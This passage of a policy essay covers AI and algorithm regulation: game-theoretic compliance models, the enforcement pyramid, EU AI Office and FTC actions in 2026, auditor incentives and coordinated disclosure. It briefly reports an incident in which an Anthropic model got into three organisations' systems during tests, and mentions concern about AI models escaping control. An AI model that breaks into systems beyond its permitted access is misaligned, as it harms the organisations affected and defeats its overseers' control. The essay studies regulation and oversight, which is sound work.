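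For an algorithm, cooperation might mean that a company shows an auditor its training data and repairs a fault without a lawsuit. But Scholz's basic model assumes that the regulator learns after each round whether the company complied, and a regulator often can't tell how hiring software treats people. Scholz recognised that this uncertainty makes cheating more tempting. If the regulator needs two years to discover an evasion instead of one, the same company values each dollar of the consequences at 64 cents. If the regulator never finds out, the company does better by cheating.

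### How much detection is enough

In an illustrative example, a company earns 3 in each period if it complies and 5 if it evades unnoticed. If someone detects the evasion, the regulator permanently stops cooperating, and the company earns 1 in every later period. The company values a unit earned next period at 0.9 of a unit earned now, and *q* is the chance that someone detects an evasion in the period it happens.

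A company that always complies can expect earnings worth 3 / (1 − 0.9) = 30. After cooperation ends, its future is worth only 1 / (1 − 0.9) = 10. Detection therefore costs it 20 from the next period onwards, which is worth 0.9 × 20 = 18 today. Evasion brings in an extra 2 now, so compliance pays only if

18*q* ≥ 2, or *q* ≥ 1/9

The threshold is about 11%, and it is the same for a company that plans to evade in every period until someone notices.

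Suppose a regulator alone would detect 5% of evasions and outside testers alone would detect 10%, and that neither rate is high enough to make complying the company's better option. If the two work independently, the chance that at least one of them detects an evasion is 1 − (0.95 × 0.90), or 14.5%, and the company does better to comply. The testers only have to find enough for the regulator to act on, even if they don't know why the system misbehaves.

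The consequences of detection matter as much as the chance of it:

| What the company earns after detection | Lowest *q* at which compliance pays |
|---|---|
| 1 permanently | 11% |
| 2 permanently | 22% |
| 2.5 permanently | 44% |
| 1 for five periods, then 3 again | 27% |
| 1 for two periods, then 3 again | 58% |
| 1 for one period, then 3 again | Compliance never pays |

Testers can raise *q*, but usually only a regulator, a court or angry customers can lower what the company earns afterwards. Permanent punishment deters best in this example, but Scholz objects that a company on a permanent blacklist has no reason to improve.

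The threshold also depends on how patient the company is. If it values the next period only 0.6 times as much as this one, *q* has to reach 67%. An AI developer that fears losing a race to its competitors may be that impatient.

Careless testers can make evasion more attractive, because a company that complies may still be falsely accused. In this example, each percentage point of risk that a complying company is falsely accused raises the threshold by two points, so a 5% risk raises it from 11% to 21%.

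Scholz found a similar problem with uneven monitoring. If inspectors get better at finding faults in cooperative companies but not in evasive ones, cooperation becomes less worthwhile. Outsiders could have this effect if they mostly test the companies that are easiest to study. They could reduce it by focusing more on the companies that disclose least.

### The pyramid of sanctions

*Responsive Regulation* (Ayres and Braithwaite, 1992) recommends much the same strategy as Scholz but starts from a different view of companies. Braithwaite had interviewed executives and watched inspections, and concluded that managers sometimes care mainly about money and sometimes about doing the right thing. A regulator that relies only on persuasion lets managers go unpunished when they put money first, while one that punishes first insults those who meant to comply. The regulator should therefore start with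 persuasion and escalate when it fails.

Ayres and Braithwaite drew the escalation as a pyramid. In their example, the regulator does most of its work at the wide base, by persuasion. Above that come a warning letter, a civil fine, a criminal prosecution, suspension of the company's licence and finally its loss. The steps in between matter because a regulator that can only close a company down will hardly ever dare to do so, and the company knows this. The heaviest penalty can also be too light. New York City's fines for unaudited hiring software, for instance, are so small that a company has little to fear however long it refuses to comply.

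Their theory predicts that a regulator with severe powers will seldom need them. A study of 96 Australian agencies found a group, including the central bank and the broadcasting regulator, that had enormous powers and almost never used them. But the data could not show whether those agencies achieved their goals, and an agency might also leave its powers unused because it is timid.

Ayres and Braithwaite also wanted to add a public-interest group as a third player. The group would see all the regulator's information, take part in its negotiations with the company, and have the same right to sue or prosecute. Most Australian states had recently given elected union safety representatives similar rights in workplaces. An organisation of job seekers could fill this role for hiring software. It would have much more power than today's outside testers, who can publish a result but can't demand a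 reply.

### What the EU and US had obtained by December 2026

The AI Office, part of the European Commission, enforces the EU AI Act's rules on general-purpose AI models. Until 2 August 2026 it could only approach developers informally, but since then it has been able to compel them, as Lawfare's *How Much Power Does the EU AI Office Actually Have?* explains. It can demand information, evaluate a model and fine the provider up to 3% of its annual sales. A lawyer quoted by The Next Web said that refusing a request, giving misleading answers or blocking an evaluation can each lead to a fine, even if the company has broken no other rule. Fines for these offences give the AI Office some of the middle steps that an enforcement pyramid needs.

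The prospect of these powers may have had an effect before they began. The EU spent months asking Anthropic for access to its Mythos model, which had raised concerns about cyberattacks. According to IAPP, an association of privacy professionals, a Commission spokesperson said the EU would make sure it got access, if needed, once the powers started in August. Anthropic agreed to give access in June. The timing fits that explanation, but Anthropic may have had other reasons, and OpenAI had offered the Commission access to a new model of its own.

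In August the Commission sent information requests to more than 30 AI companies (Borak, *AI companies get information requests from EU on safety, transparency measures*, 2026). The Commission left out some developers because it was already in close dialogue with them, according to Nemko Digital's *EU AI Act Enforcement Starts With AI Lab Security Requests* (2026). A regulator at the base of the pyramid would treat a cooperative company this way.

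The AI Office took a firmer line over the Hugging Face break-in and a similar incident in which an Anthropic model got into the systems of three organisations. OpenAI and Anthropic volunteered documents, but the AI Office judged these insufficient and sent formal requests, according to *‘AI must remain under human direction’* (Constantin, 2026), which draws on a Euronews report. On 6 December, *EU 'currently assessing' OpenAI and Anthropic replies as probes loom* (Stanciuc, 2026) reported that the Commission was still studying the replies and might open formal proceedings that month or in January. The Commission had not yet fined either company.

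The Commission's threat is weaker if the law does not cover what happened. The AI Act exempts research, and both incidents took place during tests. The Commission might argue that the companies failed to assess the risks of their internal research, but some lawyers doubt that the act covers this. The AI Office is also small. About 40 of its 140 staff work on AI safety, according to the news agency Agence Europe.

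The US Federal Trade Commission (FTC) has no comparable AI law, so it is using its general power to investigate unfair or deceptive business practices. In mid-October it confirmed that it had subpoenaed Anthropic and OpenAI, reportedly for documents on safety incidents, safeguards and privacy (CBS News, *FTC issues subpoenas to Anthropic and OpenAI over safety incidents*, 2026). Later that month it demanded testimony from Anthropic's executives and said that people at other AI companies had received similar demands (Axios, *The FTC is demanding Anthropic execs testify in expanding AI safety probe*, 2026). Anthropic said the investigation could lead to significant costs and changes to its models' design. By early December no findings had become public.

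Outside tests could be especially useful to the FTC. To show that a company deceived people, the agency has to compare what the company told them with what its product did, and outsiders can often observe both.

### Whether pressure makes companies more secretive

A company that fears punishment may tell a regulator less and write less down. Ayres and Braithwaite observed that friendly inspectors got far more information than those who behaved like tough law enforcers. In nursing homes in Australia and the United States, inspections rarely passed without a useful tip from a member of staff. Heyes (1994) cites extensive anecdotal evidence that companies had made their activities harder for environmental inspectors to examine.

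If a company reacts to outside testing by hiding its records, this could cancel out the benefit of the testing. In the worked example, testers who detect 10% of evasions raise the total chance of detection from 5% to 14.5%. If hiding the records cuts the regulator's own chance from 5% to 1%, the total is only 10.9%, and evasion becomes profitable again.

Lawmakers can reduce this risk by requiring companies to keep certain records and by punishing a missing record more severely than an unflattering one. Regulators can also treat companies more leniently when they report their own faults. Even without pressure from a regulator, companies sometimes suppress bad news. Raji and colleagues mention Google researchers who lost their jobs after criticising large language models, and reports that Facebook suppressed its own researchers' warnings about bias and misinformation. These replies don't fully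 answer the objection, because no law can make engineers write down doubts they would rather raise in conversation.

### Whether rewards for catching companies drive out good auditors

*Both eyes open* (Bova et al., 2024) models a market in which AI companies must hire private auditors and the government pays the auditors an incentive. An auditor chooses whether to be good or poor. Good auditors detect 60% of unsafe companies and earn 1 less per company because their tools and staff cost more. Poor auditors detect nothing. The government can't tell the two apart, but companies know which kind they have before they decide whether to behave safely.

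Suppose that the government pays a bounty of 1.2 for each unsafe company an auditor catches. Companies with good auditors behave safely, so those auditors have nobody to catch and can't recover their costs. They stop investing, and the companies become unsafe again. Bova et al. call bounties of this kind "adversarial incentives". They propose paying every auditor 1.2 per company and taking the money back if the auditor misses unsafe behaviour. When companies adapt to their auditors, the auditors earn the following:

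| Government's payment | Good auditor, safe company | Poor auditor, unsafe company |
|---|---|---|
| Bounty for catching an unsafe company | −1 | 0 |
| Payment that the government takes back after a miss | 0.2 | 0 |

A good auditor does better than a poor one only under the second scheme, which depends on the government discovering what auditors missed, for example by monitoring accidents. Even then, some auditors in the simulations remained poor. The benefits were also weaker with about ten AI companies than with 50, which matters because only a handful of companies develop the most advanced models.

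"Adversarial" here describes how the government pays auditors, not whether they work without the company's consent. The result also depends on companies knowing how good their auditor is before they choose how to behave, so secret outside tests are less vulnerable to the problem.

However, outside testers have a similar incentive. A newspaper gains readers by exposing a biased algorithm, but very few by reporting that an algorithm is fair. If companies improve, newspapers may lose interest in testing them. Foundations and governments that fund outside testing should therefore pay for regular tests whatever the results.

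### Capture and thick skins

Scholz's game relies on repeated contact between the regulator and the company, but it can also lead the regulator to take the company's side, which economists call capture. The Australian agencies were more likely to be cooperative if they regulated few companies in a single industry, sent the same inspectors back each time and recruited from that industry. Ayres and Braithwaite admit that the same conditions make capture and corruption more likely. The AI Office deals with few leading developers, and it may need staff who have worked for them.

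Regulators traditionally guard against capture by rotating inspectors, but this also prevents trust from developing. Ayres and Braithwaite preferred to rely on a public-interest group, because it could challenge a regulator that was too lenient. A company might capture the group as well, so they wanted rival groups to be able to compete to replace the captured one.

The EU has nothing quite like this for AI. The European Commission consults a panel of independent experts, which held a special meeting on 9 October about AI models escaping control. But the Commission says the panel's members have signed declarations of confidentiality, so outsiders can't judge whether developers that didn't receive the August requests had earned the Commission's trust or only had its sympathy.

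Large companies may also be able to ignore bad publicity. Braithwaite and Brent Fisse interviewed executives at large corporations that had been through public scandals and found that financial damage was not widespread. Yet the executives cared deeply about their own and their companies' reputations, which may explain why publicity sometimes works without hurting profits. *Actionable Auditing* found that the companies named in *Gender Shades* improved their software. Northpointe, however, went on selling COMPAS.

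In the worked example, if exposure reduces the company's earnings only from 3 to 2.8 per period, the company will evade even if detection is certain. With such a company, outside testers need a regulator or a court to act on what they find. The regulator may also need the testers, as New York City's regulator did when it chose which employers to review.

### Warning the company before publishing

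Auditors can borrow coordinated disclosure from computer security. A researcher who finds a flaw in a program warns the company privately, sets a deadline, and publishes when the deadline passes, whether or not the company has fixed the flaw. Publishing the flaw immediately could let attackers use it before the company fixes it, but if the researcher told only the company, it might do nothing. Project Zero, a Google team that looks for flaws in widely used software, normally allows 90 days, but only seven if attackers are already using the flaw.

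This resembles tit for tat, because the finder starts by cooperating and the company knows what will happen if it doesn't cooperate. A threat to publish by a fixed deadline is also more believable than a threat to publish some day.

Auditors of algorithms have already warned companies before publishing their findings. The pymetrics auditors agreed to delay publication by 30 days, and the *Gender Shades* researchers sent the companies their results before publishing. Testers can warn a company more safely if it has offered a safe harbour.

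A long deadline suits some findings much better than others:

| Finding | Is a long deadline suitable? | Reason |
|---|---|---|
| A prompt makes a chatbot explain how to build a weapon | Yes | Publication would help attackers, and the developer may be able to block the prompt |
| A coding error denies people a benefit | No, but a short one may be | The agency can correct the error quickly, but people lose money while they wait |
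| Hiring software selects too few women | Usually not | Applicants lose jobs every day, and nobody can exploit the finding |
| A shop charges customers different prices for the same item | No | The company already knows, and a warning would give it time to hide the evidence |
| A risk score satisfies one standard of fairness but not another | No | The two sides do not agree on what a repair would be |

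Software flaws are often harmless until an attacker finds them, but a biased algorithm harms people even if nobody knows about it. If hiring software wrongly rejects 50 applicants a day, a 90-day deadline means another 4,500 wrongful rejections. A week is usually enough for the company to point out a mistake in the test.

Testers who warn a company before publishing should save their evidence first, because the company may change the system. They can also tell the regulator on the same day, so that the regulator can order the company to preserve its records. When the company announces a repair, the testers should try new cases, because the company may have fixed only the examples they sent. They should publish even if the repair works, because people the software has already rejected may want to challenge the decision.
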